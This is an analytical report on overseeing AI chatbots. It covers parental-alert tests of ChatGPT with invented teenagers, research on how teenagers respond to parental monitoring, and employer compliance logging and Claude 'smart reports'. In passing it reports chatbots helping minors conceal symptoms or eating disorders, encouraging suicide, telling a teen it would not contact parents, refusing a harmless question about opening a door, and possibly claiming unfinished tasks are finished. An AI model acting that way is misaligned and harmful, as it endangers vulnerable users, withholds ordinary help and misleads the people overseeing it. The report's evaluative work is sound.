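- Amara, 14, whose mother is dead and whose father is abusive, starts with a break-up and goes on to ask for help in planning her death.
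- Priya, 13, has a history of self-harm and keeps asking how to hurt herself more seriously, sometimes pretending that the question is about school or cooking.
- Vivian, 17, has already had residential treatment for an eating disorder and wants support for eating less, although she has been fainting.
- Elise, 16, describes a year of purging that she hides from her family.

Each conversation was set to last 15, 30 or 45 minutes, or less than 5, and two of the teenagers also had 60-minute conversations. All included explicit statements about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating from the first few exchanges. OpenAI aims to alert a parent within an hour, but no alert came in that time or afterwards.

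The other evidence comes from two accounts that the testers used for a broad set of mental-health prompts. Both belonged to supposed 13-year-olds with linked parents. Child psychiatrists had decided beforehand which prompts should lead a chatbot to suggest a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a doctor.

| | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that warranted a crisis resource | 541 | 251 |
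| Alerts | 2 | 2 |
| When they arrived | 3 hours and 3 days after the first crisis-level message | Within the hour of testing on that topic |

Three of the four alerts concerned suicide or self-harm, and one concerned disordered eating. The two sent after the launch did not give the time of the conversation, so a parent would find it hard to tell how recent the danger was. OpenAI did not repeat them, although the testers continued with the same subjects.

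For comparison, Common Sense Media says that when it tested AI mental-health apps made for teenagers, similar statements led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes. It accepts that a general product with a worldwide audience may reasonably work differently.

### Why two alerts in 541 prompts is not the recall

Recall is the share of cases a system catches, and a case here is a teenager in danger, not a single message. ChatGPT's two alerts for 541 prompts therefore don't show that it catches 0.4% of crises. If a girl sends 40 messages about suicide in one evening, a perfect system might send her mother one email, which would be a rate of only 2.5% in alerts per prompt.

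The psychiatrists' standard was also broader than OpenAI's. They marked prompts that deserved a pointer to professional help, while OpenAI says it looks for acute distress before it contacts a parent about self-harm. A message about weeks of low mood could easily meet the psychiatrists' standard but not OpenAI's. One account was also used for prompts about 13 different conditions, which made it unlike any real teenager's. Counting by account is equally misleading, because both long-running accounts eventually produced an alert, so recall would be 100%.

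To measure recall, testers would need many separate accounts, each with one realistic crisis, and would count how many led to an alert in time to be useful. The experiment with the four invented teenagers comes much closer to this, and the alert system caught none of them. To measure precision, testers would also need accounts of teenagers who are not in crisis but write sad songs, study *Romeo and Juliet* or complain about their parents. Common Sense Media reports no such test of the alerts, so its results don't show how often ChatGPT alarms parents for no reason.

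### The three-hour wait

After reviewing a draft of the assessment, OpenAI explained the lack of alerts by telling the testers that accounts must be linked for about three hours before a parent can receive them. The version of its help page *Parental controls in ChatGPT* from around the start of August doesn't mention a wait. In the current version, OpenAI tells parents that the wait may be "up to a few hours".

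The testers rechecked their test accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. They still conclude that alerts depend on a history of worrying conversations rather than on how serious any one message is.

How far OpenAI's reply weakens the result depends on how many accounts fall into each group, and Common Sense Media doesn't give the numbers. If ChatGPT caught half of all such conversations, it would miss all thirteen accounts by chance only about once in 8,000 tests. If only four of the thirteen had been linked for long enough to count, it would miss all four once in 16, which is weak evidence. Both calculations also treat the accounts as independent, although several shared the same script.

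OpenAI announced its eating-disorder alerts on 18 August but, according to Common Sense Media, did not switch them on until 10 September. No session with Vivian or Elise before that date could have triggered one, however long the accounts had been linked.

The testers' explanation may also conflict with their dates. They write that the two alerts after the launch came only once the account had been tested for weeks. But they date the suicide and self-harm alert to 28 August, three days after the second round of testing began. Unless the account was already in use before that round, it had at most a few days of history. A delay after linking would explain this alert at least as well as a long build-up would.

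They also suggest that a teenager who has used ChatGPT for months of homework would get no more protection than a new user when first mentioning suicide. This may be true, but they didn't test it, since the accounts in the experiment were empty and the long-running accounts were full of crisis prompts. A better test would link all the accounts a week ahead, fill half of them with homework questions, and then run the same four scripts.

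Still, some accounts were past the three-hour wait and produced no alert in response to explicit statements, which is a bad result for a safety feature. The wait is also a weakness. A mother who discovers that her son has been talking to ChatGPT about suicide may well link their accounts immediately, but she can't count on an alert for the next few hours. OpenAI doesn't say whether a concern that arises during the wait leads to an alert afterward, but in the experiment it evidently did not.

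Common Sense Media lists several other limits. The two rounds of testing ran one after the other, so any change between them could come from a new underlying model rather than the teen features. The testers worked only in the San Francisco Bay Area and did not try voice conversations or group chats. They did not calculate how well their raters agreed.

Many teenagers aren't covered by the alerts. OpenAI can't alert a parent who has not linked an account, and it has not said how many have. Teenagers who sign up as adults may also miss the protections. Over seven days, the testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, mentioning locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never moved these accounts into the teen version, even when a tester claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged that age in its reply.

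### False alarms and missed cases

A more sensitive system would miss fewer teenagers in crisis but send more false alarms. Because few teenagers are in crisis at any one time, it would send many extra false alarms for each additional teenager it identified. The following figures are invented, since no company has published real ones.

Suppose 10,000 teenagers have linked accounts, and 50 of them are in crisis in a given month. The detector flags 80% of those 50 and wrongly flags 1% of the other teenagers.

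- Of the 50 in crisis, it flags 40 and misses 10.
- Of the other 9,950, it flags 1%, or about 100.
- Parents therefore receive about 140 alerts, of which 40 are real. The precision is 29%.

When a parent receives an alert from this system, the child is therefore probably not in crisis, even though the detector is right about 99% of the teenagers who are fine. False alarms also add up. If they occurred at random each month, about 11% of the teenagers who were never in crisis would have at least one within a year.

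The company can change the results by moving the threshold, the amount of evidence the detector needs before it flags someone. Here is the same invented population with three settings:

| Threshold | Recall | Others wrongly flagged | True alarms | Missed cases | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 96% | 5% | 48 | 2 | About 500 | 9% |
| Middle | 80% | 1% | 40 | 10 | About 100 | 29% |
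| Strict | 50% | 0.1% | 25 | 25 | About 10 | 71% |

With the strict setting, most alerts are real, but half the teenagers in crisis are missed. The loose setting misses only two of them but sends frightening false alarms to about 500 families. Some of those parents will stop believing the alerts, and some of their children will no longer confide in anyone.

Both OpenAI and Meta say they would rather alert parents too often than too seldom. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it would sometimes send an alert when there was no real danger, and that it thought this better than staying silent. Common Sense Media's results look more like what a high threshold for sending alerts would produce, at least for new accounts. But without figures from OpenAI on how many alerts it sends and how many prove justified, nobody outside the company can tell where the threshold is.

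Human reviewers can improve the trade-off. Suppose that in the middle case they pass on 90% of the true alarms and discard 80% of the false ones. Parents then receive 36 true alarms and 20 false ones, so precision rises to 64%, while the number of missed cases rises from 10 to 14. But to discard those false alarms, company staff have to review conversations from about 100 teenagers who were in no danger, and most of those teenagers and their parents will never learn of it. Meta describes its manual review as a way to spare parents needless distress. It does that, but it also lets company staff read conversations that parents are not allowed to see.

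Even a correct alert can go to the wrong person. Amara, the 14-year-old in the experiment, has no mother and lives with an abusive father, who would presumably receive any alert about her. Common Sense Media counts the missing alerts in her case as failures, like the others. But a careful reviewer who had read her messages might have hesitated to send one, and would have been right to look for another way to get her help.

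### What the testers found by reading the replies

The alerts respond to the teenager's messages. OpenAI's August help page describes the first step as detecting *prompts* that indicate a serious concern about self-harm.

Common Sense Media judged ChatGPT itself by its replies. Testers ran the same 390 mental-health prompts before and after the launch. The psychiatrists judged that 201 of these prompts warranted a crisis resource. Testers recorded what each reply recommended, and at least three clinical experts scored its quality.

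| Replies to the 201 prompts that | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Did at least one of these | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

After the launch, ChatGPT offered no crisis resource in about 52 of the 201 cases where the psychiatrists wanted one. Changes in some subjects were much larger than the averages. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% for drugs and alcohol. ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource for 27 of 30 questions about attention deficit disorder, none of which called for one.

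It is debatable whether the replies got worse overall. The testers did not count "tell a trusted adult" as a resource, and ChatGPT gave that advice more often after the launch. The clinicians thought much of the advice was sound and some of it better than before. In one series of messages about an eating disorder, ChatGPT recognised signs of physical danger, refused to help the girl hide her behaviour from her mother, and kept urging her to see a doctor. But ChatGPT had almost stopped asking questions. A counsellor who heard that a friend had sent a goodbye message and stopped answering would want to know where the friend was. Before the launch, virtually all of ChatGPT's replies to the crisis prompts contained at least one question, often to check whether the teenager was safe or felt faint at that moment, compared with only 13% afterwards.

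Other faults appeared only in the wording of individual replies. One tester described going three days without sleep and hearing voices, then claimed to have been joking and told ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from its memory, though it also suggested talking to an adult. Under OpenAI's rules for users under 18, the model is not supposed to help a minor hide symptoms from a trusted caregiver. In another conversation, on an account with parental alerts on, ChatGPT told the supposed teenager that it would not contact parents. The model itself may be unable to contact them, but OpenAI can, and a teenager could easily take the reply as a promise that nobody would find out.

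A parent who relied on the alerts would have learned none of this. For the account that the testers used after the launch, the parent received two emails in several weeks, both about the child. If OpenAI had sent an email for every crisis, the parent would have learned much more about the child but still nothing about the missing hotline numbers. Better alerts would make ChatGPT safer for some teenagers, but they would not help parents check how it behaves.

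The alerts also leave OpenAI in control of what parents see. Its software flags conversations, its reviewers decide what to pass on, and parents have no transcript to check that decision against. Bark could in principle do better where it captures both sides of a conversation, but its customers would still have to read the chatbot's replies and be able to recognize a good one, which Common Sense Media needed psychiatrists to do.

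The testers got OpenAI to make a change, which no parent could have done. They shared their draft with the company, which replied about the three-hour wait and then changed its help page to mention the wait. OpenAI corrected the instructions, not the model, but it did so because outsiders ran a test and published it.

Their method also protected real teenagers' privacy, because the children were invented. But while scripts written by adults can show that ChatGPT fails to mention a hotline when someone describes depression in a certain way, they can't show how many real teenagers describe it that way or what those teenagers do after reading the reply.

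## Studies of parents who monitor their teenagers

A parent who starts reading a teenager's chats may change what the teenager says next, both to the chatbot and at home. Tests with invented teenagers can't detect this. For more than 25 years, psychologists have studied how teenagers in real families respond to monitoring, mostly in older forms, such as a mother asking where her son was on Friday night or looking through her daughter's things. A teenager who feels watched loses some privacy and may also start hiding the conversations a parent most needs to see.

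### Where parents' knowledge comes from

By the late 1990s, many studies had found that teenagers whose parents monitored them closely got into less trouble, and experts advised parents to monitor more. In *A Historical Overview of the Field*, Tilton-Weaver and Marshall recall television advertisements that asked parents whether they knew where their children were at ten o'clock.

Stattin and Kerr (2000), in *Parental Monitoring*, pointed out that these studies had typically measured what parents knew, not what they did to find out. Researchers asked teenagers how much their parents really knew about where they went and what they did there. But a father may know his son was at the skate park because he checked or because his son told him.

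To separate these possibilities, Stattin and Kerr surveyed 703 fourteen-year-olds in central Sweden and their parents. They asked about three sources of the parents' knowledge: disclosure (how much the teenager told them), solicitation (how much they asked), and control (in this research, rules that require a teenager to say where they are going and with whom).

Parents' knowledge of their teenagers' activities came mainly from what the teenagers chose to tell them. This disclosure also had the closest link with delinquency, whether the measure was general rule-breaking or contact with the police. The pattern was the same in the parents' and the teenagers' answers, for boys and girls, and for teenagers with and without behaviour problems. Stattin and Kerr concluded that surveillance was not the best thing to recommend to parents, and that researchers should find out what makes teenagers willing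 to talk.

A survey taken at one moment can't establish what causes what. A boy who spent the afternoon shoplifting has good reason not to say where he was, so delinquency may lead to silence at least as easily as the reverse. The disclosure scale was also flawed as a measure of voluntary disclosure, which is how Kerr and Stattin had described it. Some of its questions were about keeping secrets, and Tilton-Weaver and Marshall note that only one asked whether the teenager was willing to tell.

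The narrower finding, that parents learn mostly from what their children tell them, has held up well. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall cite studies in Chile, the Philippines and the United States in which parents who tried to monitor did not always learn anything. Some Chilean teenagers told their parents almost everything without being actively monitored. *The Swedish longitudinal Gothenland Millennium Cohort for studying wellbeing from early adolescence*, which describes a newer study, also reports that children's disclosure is the strongest predictor of what parents know. It adds that parents often overestimate how much they know and how much their children talk to them.

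### Following the same families over time

In a longitudinal study, researchers survey the same people repeatedly, so they can test whether teenagers whose parents monitored them more in the first year committed fewer offences in the second, allowing for how many they had committed in the first. They can also test whether a teenager's offences change what the parents do. These tests show which change came first, but they can't rule out that something else, such as a divorce or a new group of friends, affected both the monitoring and the offending.

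Kerr, Stattin and Burk published a test of this kind in 2010, using data from a Swedish municipality where researchers followed 10- to 18-year-olds and their parents for five years. Kerr summarises the results of that study and others from the same project in *Bortom föräldraskap*, the final report on a grant from 2005. More monitoring did not predict less delinquency later. Parents' behaviour looked more like a reaction to their children's problems than a cause of them. Parents of difficult teenagers monitored them less and withdrew emotionally. Parents' angry outbursts and coldness, however, did predict more delinquency.

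Keijsers and colleagues, whose work Tilton-Weaver and Marshall review, found something similar in the Netherlands. Between the ages of 13 and 16, as delinquency rose and teenagers told their parents less, parents relaxed their control. If parents of delinquent teenagers tend to give up monitoring them, monitored teenagers will look better behaved than others even if monitoring has no effect. This could explain much of the older evidence for monitoring.

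Monitoring may still have a real effect, though probably a small one. *Associations of Parental Monitoring and Behavioral Control with Substance Use in Adolescents* (2026) combines 571 studies with about two million participants, some of them young adults. The correlation between monitoring or control and substance use was −0.16. If half of all teenagers drank and half had parents who monitored them closely, that correlation would mean that 42% of the closely monitored teenagers drank, compared with 58% of the others.

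That figure includes both parents' effect on teenagers and teenagers' effect on parents. In the studies that could separate the two over time, the association was −0.08 in each direction. More monitoring predicted slightly less substance use later, and more substance use predicted slightly less monitoring later. The correlation was strongest in studies that measured parents' knowledge or teenagers' disclosure and weakest in those that measured how much parents asked, which fits Stattin and Kerr's argument. It was also strongest in the middle teenage years.

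*A Longitudinal Examination of the Bidirectional Associations Among Perceived Parenting Behaviors* (2011), a four-year survey of 2,941 high-school students, also found effects in both directions, in this case between parents' knowledge and problem behaviour. But parents may again have got this knowledge from the teenager, so the finding doesn't show that watching more closely would have the same benefit.

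### Does asking make teenagers talk?

Longitudinal studies have found mixed results on whether teenagers tell their parents more when their parents ask questions. *A Longitudinal Study of Parental Solicitation, Rule-Setting, and Psychological Control* (Selçuk, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work in which asking predicted more disclosure among Canadian teenagers, and among Dutch teenagers when mothers filled in the questionnaires. Asking did not predict more disclosure in most of the other longitudinal studies, including American and Swedish ones.

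Selçuk and colleagues then ran their own study, surveying 1,215 teenagers in eight countries, including Sweden, Italy, Kenya and Thailand, at ages 13, 15 and 16. Neither parents' questions nor their rules predicted disclosure over time. But teenagers who reported more psychological control, in which parents make a child feel guilty or withdraw affection to get their way, came to feel overcontrolled, and those who felt overcontrolled told their parents less.

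However, when Selçuk and colleagues removed the questions about secrecy from their measure of disclosure, parents' questions did predict more disclosure. The old flaw in the disclosure scale may explain some of the disagreement. A parent's questions may get a teenager to say more about school and friends but keep just as many secrets, which matter most to a parent worried about late-night conversations with a chatbot.

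Asking teenagers questions doesn't seem to increase disclosure everywhere. *Cross-Cultural Examination of Links between Parent–Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Psychological Problems* reports separate results for 12 cultural groups. Parents' questions at age 13 predicted more disclosure at 15 in only two groups, both American, with standardised coefficients of 0.25 and 0.31. Rules predicted less disclosure in two groups and made no clear difference in the other ten. With 24 tests, about one such result should occur by chance. The study covers all eight countries in Selçuk and colleagues' study and may include some of the same families, so the two may not be independent evidence.

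Diary studies compare a family with itself from one day to the next, which removes stable differences between families, such as how talkative they are. Selçuk and colleagues write that these studies suggest asking can prompt disclosure in daily life, particularly when the mother asks. However, parents may ask more and teenagers may disclose more on good days, even if the asking has no effect. Timescale probably matters too, since a question can start a conversation that evening without making a teenager more open a year later.

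### Which kinds of control help, and for whom

The benefits that do appear depend on the kind of monitoring and the teenager. In the Gothenland cohort, parents' rules helped to prevent criminal behaviour, but their questions had no similar benefit and could even make matters worse for adventurous teenagers and those who got on badly with their parents.

Laird and colleagues found almost the opposite among younger American adolescents, according to Tilton-Weaver and Marshall. Mothers' questions were associated with falling delinquency among adolescents who spent a lot of time unsupervised or who doubted that their parents had any right to know. These two results are hard to reconcile, though the adolescents differed in age and country, and doubting a parent's authority isn't the same as having a bad relationship. It would be risky to advise a family based on either study.

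Age seems to matter for rules as well. One Swedish study asked teenagers' friends how they behaved instead of relying on the teenagers' guesses. Rules predicted friends who were less delinquent in the older groups and more delinquent in the younger ones. Another Swedish study found that rules predicted less rule-breaking but also lower self-esteem. When monitoring became restrictive, teenagers felt overcontrolled, which predicted more rule-breaking and symptoms of depression. Parents could therefore improve or worsen a teenager's behaviour with what they would probably consider the same policy.

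### Snooping and secrecy

Unlike asking questions or setting rules, reading a teenager's diary or searching their phone doesn't require the teenager's cooperation. *"Snooping" as a Distinct Parental Monitoring Strategy* reports three studies of parents and adolescents, which found that snooping differed from asking and setting rules in how often parents did it, how invaded teenagers felt, and how it was linked to poor communication and problem behaviour. Opening a teenager's chat history in secret is clearly snooping, but opening it with the teenager's knowledge and agreement is closer to setting a rule.

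In 2013, Hawk and colleagues reported that parents who snooped on their children later knew less about them. The likely reason is that teenagers notice the snooping and start to hide things.

But reverse causation is a serious problem here, and it works differently than in studies of ordinary monitoring. Parents may stop asking a difficult teenager where he has been, yet search his room the day they find a knife. Suppose that 20 teenagers in 100 are in crisis and that reading their messages has no effect. If parents read the messages of half the teenagers in crisis and 10% of the rest, they read the messages of 18 teenagers, 10 of whom (56%) are in crisis, compared with 12% of the teenagers whose messages nobody reads. In a survey of these families, snooping would look very harmful.

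Hawk and colleagues followed families over time, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. A parent may notice a change in a teenager who is beginning to withdraw before it shows up in any questionnaire. If the parent then snoops and the withdrawal continues, the snooping appears to have caused it.

In a 2009 experiment, Kakihara and Tilton-Weaver gave American teenagers stories about parents who exercised moderate or high control over either safety or personal matters. The teenagers saw high control as intrusive and as a sign that the child mattered less to the parents. They reacted most negatively to high control over personal matters. Because the researchers set each parent's level of control, the reactions can't be explained by troubled teenagers causing their parents to be stricter. But the parents were fictional, and the study measured the teenagers' opinions of them, not how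 the teenagers would behave.

Conversations with a chatbot are often about personal matters of this kind. A teenager who accepts that her mother may ask when she'll be home could easily resent her mother reading a chat about a crush.

### Control apps

Software that monitors or restricts a child's phone is the closest precedent for monitoring chatbots. Ghosh and colleagues studied children's reviews of these apps in 2018. Most reviews gave the lowest rating, and the children complained that the apps were too restrictive and invaded their privacy. Children who don't mind an app have little reason to review it, so the reviews are good evidence of what children object to, but not of how many object. Stoilova and colleagues reviewed the wider research on parental controls in 2023 and found benefits in some studies and harm or no effect in others.

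*Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that children regularly get round such restrictions. It also cites work suggesting that children whose parents rely too heavily on restrictions learn less self-regulation and cope worse with online risks when they are older. Teaching children to notice and manage risks seems to work better. These findings have the same weakness as the research on snooping, because parents may install strict software after something has gone wrong.

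### What parents notice about chatbots

*What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, September 2026) compares how parents and teenagers write about AI companions. The researchers collected Reddit posts from two teenage and six parenting communities, dating from January 2023 to July 2026. A language model searched them for posts about young people using AI for company, emotional support, role-play or romance, and kept 1,489 from the teenage communities and 139 from the parenting ones. A second model labelled each post with whichever of 20 themes applied. For the themes that came up often enough to check, its labels agreed moderately to very well with those of two human coders on a sample of 100 posts.

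| Theme | Teenage communities | Parenting communities |
|---|---|---|
| Use for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Romantic or sexual use | 25% | 36% |
| Risk: sexual or age-inappropriate content | 6% | 47% |
| Risk: attachment or dependence | 19% | 16% |
| Benefit: emotional support | 27% | 5% |

Berkane and colleagues attribute the differences to what an outsider can see. Parents know about dependence because they notice signs such as a light on at two in the morning. Sexual messages stand out when a parent scrolls through a chat log. But a conversation about a fight with a friend looks ordinary, and a parent who comes across it may not realise how much the teenager relies on such conversations. On this account, parents most often miss emotional support, which is the subject teenagers write about most.

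The pattern is probably too strong to be chance, even with only 139 posts from parents, but the explanation is less certain. Parents usually post because they have discovered something or want advice. A father who knows that his daughter talks to ChatGPT about her friends, and doesn't mind, has no reason to write about it, so researchers can't tell him apart from a father who doesn't know. The posts also don't come from the same families, and many of the parents were writing about young children. Asking parents and their own teenagers about the same conversations would be a better test.

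Other evidence, however, suggests that parents know little about their teenagers' use of AI. Driscoll and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 64% of parents did not know that their teenager had used generative AI. Berkane and colleagues cite another study, in which only about a fifth of parents said they had talked with their child in the past six months about appropriate AI use.

Among Reddit posts in which parents described doing something about AI companions, 39% mentioned restricting access, 37% mentioned supervision (mostly reading chat logs), and 32% mentioned talking to the child about rules or risks. Only 3% mentioned using the chatbot together, and those posts were about young children. Some parents began to search after a crisis. One went through a child's phone after an episode of self-harm and found a companion app. Cases like this make it hard to tell whether monitoring causes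 problems or follows them.

One parent found that a chatbot had given a child ways to conceal an eating disorder. Another read a chat history in which the chatbot had encouraged a daughter towards suicide, and several described innocent role-play that turned sexual. Only 4% of parents' posts mentioned harmful content or advice. Parents who read transcripts can therefore find serious faults, but a handful of posts, set against a very large number of families, can't be used to estimate how common those faults are.

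Teenagers reported faults too, without anyone reading their chats. Some objected that romantic characters kept turning sexual against their wishes. One described a chatbot defending ideal waist and leg sizes, and worries about body ideals did not appear in the parents' posts. Another described an AI telling someone who used it as a therapist that they had no worth. Stattin and Kerr's point about disclosure seems to apply to chatbots as well. The teenager has seen every reply, and a parent or researcher who gets the teenager to talk may learn more than one who reads the log looking for trouble.

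### What parents want to see

Driscoll and colleagues interviewed 24 American parents of children aged 6 to 18. They showed each parent up to 12 invented exchanges that looked like ChatGPT conversations, each with one message from a child and one reply. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote the exchanges. Four other parents had rated 66 candidates, and the researchers mainly kept those that seemed realistic but divided opinion about how worrying they were. The study therefore helps explain what parents object to, but it can't show how often they would object to ordinary conversations.

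Twenty of the 24 parents worried about what the child might be planning. A child asks how to start a small fire in the bedroom without getting caught, and for most parents the quality of the reply hardly matters after that. But parents also had plenty to say about the replies:

- Thirteen thought that a reply had missed what the child really meant. When a child asked how to open a door without a key, the model refused and cited safety and the law. One parent said the system seemed broken, since there was more than one way to read the question.
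- Eight thought that a reply didn't suit the child's age. One wanted a simpler word than "asphyxiation" in an answer about leaving the stove on.
- Five objected that a reply had introduced a dangerous idea the child hadn't asked about.

These parents were judging the model's behaviour, which most monitoring tools never prompt them to do. They could notice without training in psychology that a refusal was unhelpful or a word too hard, but they often disagreed about what the model should have said instead. A provider that collected such complaints would learn where replies go wrong for families, though it would not get one standard for everyone.

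Twenty parents wanted an alert when something looked worrying, 13 wanted full transcripts to read afterwards, and 8 wanted summaries. Many wanted more than one. Parents of younger children asked for transcripts more often, while parents of teenagers tended to prefer alerts. Their preferences depended more on the child's age and personality than on the subject of the conversation. A few mentioned the child's privacy, and some of them said that safety should come first.

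Parents may not act as they say they would in an interview. Of the 21 whose children had used a chatbot, only 11 had monitored that use or changed any settings. The examples they saw may also have made them more anxious than they would be at home. Each example was a single reply, so the interviews would not have covered a chatbot that slowly made a child dependent. Nobody asked the children, who lose privacy when their parents monitor them.

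Most of these parents wanted alerts. OpenAI and Meta already offer them, but neither company gives parents transcripts. Another study that Berkane and colleagues cite suggests that alerts may encourage parents to misjudge risk. Parents tend to treat a single mention of suicide or flirting as a high risk, while experts in child development look for patterns over time.

Driscoll and colleagues propose a compromise. Conversations would be private by default, but the parent would get an alert about a worrying one, with a suggestion to talk to the child. If that weren't enough, the parent could get more access for a stated reason and a limited time, with the child's knowledge. This fits the research on snooping fairly well because nothing happens in secret. Nobody has yet tested whether it works, or whether a frightened parent would give up the extra access.

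### How much carries over to AI

The strongest finding in this field is that parents know mainly what their children tell them, but it applies only partly to AI conversations. Stattin and Kerr's 2000 study looked at fourteen-year-olds whose parents had few ways to find out what happened on a Friday night except to ask. A parent who can open the transcript of a chatbot conversation no longer depends on the child to tell them about it.

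That holds only until the teenager reacts. One parent on Reddit knew that a daughter was deleting her chats, and a teenager can also switch to another app or borrow a friend's phone. The research on secrecy therefore applies better to AI chats than the research on knowledge does. A chat about loneliness is at least as private as most of what parents have snooped on before, and it is easier to hide than a diary. Secretly reading such chats would probably make many teenagers more guarded, although the size of the effect is a guess.

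The average effects on behaviour apply poorly to parents reading AI conversations. Most of these studies measured delinquency, drinking or drug use, while a parent reading AI conversations is often looking for signs of suicide or an eating disorder. A correlation of −0.08 over a large population is also very weak evidence about emergencies. If a father reads one message and gets his son to a hospital that night, reading it was worth the loss of trust, but a survey of a thousand ordinary families would never show that benefit. The longitudinal studies mainly followed teenagers, so they offer little guidance on a seven-year-old, whose parents have a much better case for reading everything.

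Reading a teenager's chatbot conversations also carries a risk that curfews and questions about homework don't. Some teenagers on Reddit wrote that they had nobody else to confide in, and an earlier study found that teenagers expected a chatbot to keep secrets because it is outside their social world. If such a teenager learns that a parent reads the chats, she may stop confiding in the chatbot without starting to confide in the parent. That could be good or bad for her, depending on what the chatbot was telling her.

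A randomised trial could settle much of this. A provider could randomly assign consenting families to three groups, in which parents get alerts, transcripts or neither. Random assignment would spread troubled teenagers evenly across the groups. Six months later, researchers could measure how much the teenagers tell their parents and whether they have moved to another chatbot.

The last of those measurements also matters for checking the model. If teenagers take their most sensitive conversations elsewhere once they know a parent is reading, the remaining transcripts will be mostly homework and jokes. The chatbot would appear to the parent to behave well, because the conversations in which it might behave badly would be missing.

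## What employers and schools record, and how they use it

Employers and universities that pay for ChatGPT can get the full text of conversations, which OpenAI refuses to give parents. The software that searches these records looks mainly for leaked data and misconduct by staff. In the best-documented case of customers catching a fault in a deployed AI product, the customers were programmers who had kept their own logs.

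### What an administrator can get

The Compliance Platform for ChatGPT Enterprise and its education version, ChatGPT Edu, supplies logs from all the accounts an organisation runs. According to OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024), the records include memories, the notes ChatGPT keeps about a user from one chat to the next. Only the owner of the organisation's workspace can grant access to the messages themselves.

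An employee can lock a chat with a PIN, but this only stops people from opening it inside ChatGPT. OpenAI still includes the messages in the logs. It keeps the logs for 30 days and advises customers who need them longer to download them continuously. Customers decide how long to keep the downloaded copies.

Anthropic offers a similar service for Claude Enterprise. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve and delete chats, files, and projects*, it lists every chat in the organisation, with the user's email address, unless the administrator narrows the search. It also covers sessions with Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software. Employers don't need to install anything on the programmer's laptop, because Anthropic captures sessions when they reach its servers. According to the *Compliance API FAQ*, the transcripts leave out the reasoning that the model writes before it answers and the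 definitions of the tools it could use.

Microsoft stores employees' conversations with its Copilot assistant in each user's mailbox, where an employer can search them much as it would search email. Microsoft's compliance software, Purview, can also collect conversations from ChatGPT Enterprise, and Microsoft lists Claude Enterprise among the apps Purview covers. Administrators need a specific permission to read the text in Purview's activity reports.

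| Product | How long the record lasts | What the employee can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | 30 days, or longer if the customer downloads it | Locking a chat does not keep it out |
| Claude Enterprise | Indefinitely, unless the employer sets a limit | Deleting a chat removes its text but leaves an entry |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | As long as the employer's policy sets | The employer can prevent deletion |

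Deleting a Claude chat about a medical appointment protects an employee only if the employer hasn't already copied it. Anthropic advises customers to export anything they need to keep while it is still available.

### What employers search for

OpenAI says its compliance tools are for meeting regulations, preparing for legal cases and preventing data loss. Data loss prevention software looks for confidential material, such as card numbers or patient records, and reports it or stops it from leaving the organisation. Microsoft says that on a managed Windows computer, Purview can block an employee from pasting a credit card number into ChatGPT, or show a warning that the employee can override. This check happens before the model replies, so it doesn't cover the reply.

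Microsoft says Purview's connection to ChatGPT Enterprise supports several kinds of search and review, including "insider risk management", which looks for employees who may be stealing data or breaching security. The insider-risk template for risky AI use detects attempts to reach protected material and prompt injection, which is text designed to make a model ignore its instructions. The connection doesn't support data loss prevention. Claude's records can go into similar products. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* lists Above Security, which adds employees' Claude chats and coding sessions to its insider-risk platform.

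Purview also has a ready-made policy for detecting "unethical behavior" in AI apps. It belongs to a tool for policing business conduct, not for checking the AI. The tool looks for harassment, threats, adult content and the sharing of secrets. Microsoft says the policy covers replies as well as prompts, so it might catch a model that wrote a threat, but it would be little help with one that invented a court case or quoted last year's tax rate.

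### Smart reports

Anthropic's smart reports, a beta feature that drew press attention in November 2026, come closer to assessing the model. Anthropic's *Get started with smart reports* describes how an employer produces one:

1. An owner of the organisation's Claude Enterprise account turns the feature on. It is off by default.
2. An administrator chooses a team, a period of up to 28 days and the products to cover, and can add questions for Claude to answer.
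3. Claude reads a sample of the team's transcripts.
4. It groups the sessions by the kind of work and the kind of output, such as code or analysis, and works out what each group cost.
5. It assesses what each session produced and what got in the way. These "frictions" include tools that failed, output that didn't match the request, and work that had to be done again.
6. A few hours later, the administrator gets a report with charts, and can open a group to see individual sessions, each with a date and a one-paragraph summary.

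The summaries show "User" instead of a name. An owner can allow viewers to reveal names, which is also off by default, and Anthropic logs each time someone reveals one. The employer can't turn off extra protection for some topics, including health, union activity, harassment complaints, politics, religion and feelings about a named colleague. Administrators can't ask questions about these topics, and the report doesn't summarise sessions that Claude recognises as involving them. Personal conversations appear only as a total count and cost.

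Anthropic also tells employers not to use the reports to evaluate individuals or make employment decisions, but an employer that has enabled names could ignore this. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Debuts Tool for Your Boss to Spy on Your Claude Chats*, doubts that the reports will stay anonymous, because outsiders identified people in an earlier set of supposedly anonymous data from Anthropic. A manager may not need any special technique to do the same, since in a team of four, the date and a paragraph about the task will often be enough to tell who did it.

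The reports are a promising source of evidence about Claude. "Output that didn't match the request" is a complaint about the model, and an employer could add a more specific question, such as how often Claude said a task was finished when it wasn't. Anthropic recommends using the reports to track costs, find software connections that nobody has turned on, share good examples and support the case for renewing the contract, but it doesn't suggest adding such a question.

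The reports are not independent, however, because Anthropic sells Claude and designed them, and Claude writes them. Even without deliberate bias, a model may miss its own mistakes. If Claude has learned the wrong tax rate and gives it to an accountant, it may well count the session as a success when it later reads the transcript. Anthropic's guide gives neither the sample size nor an error rate, so an employer can't tell how many faults a clean report might have missed.

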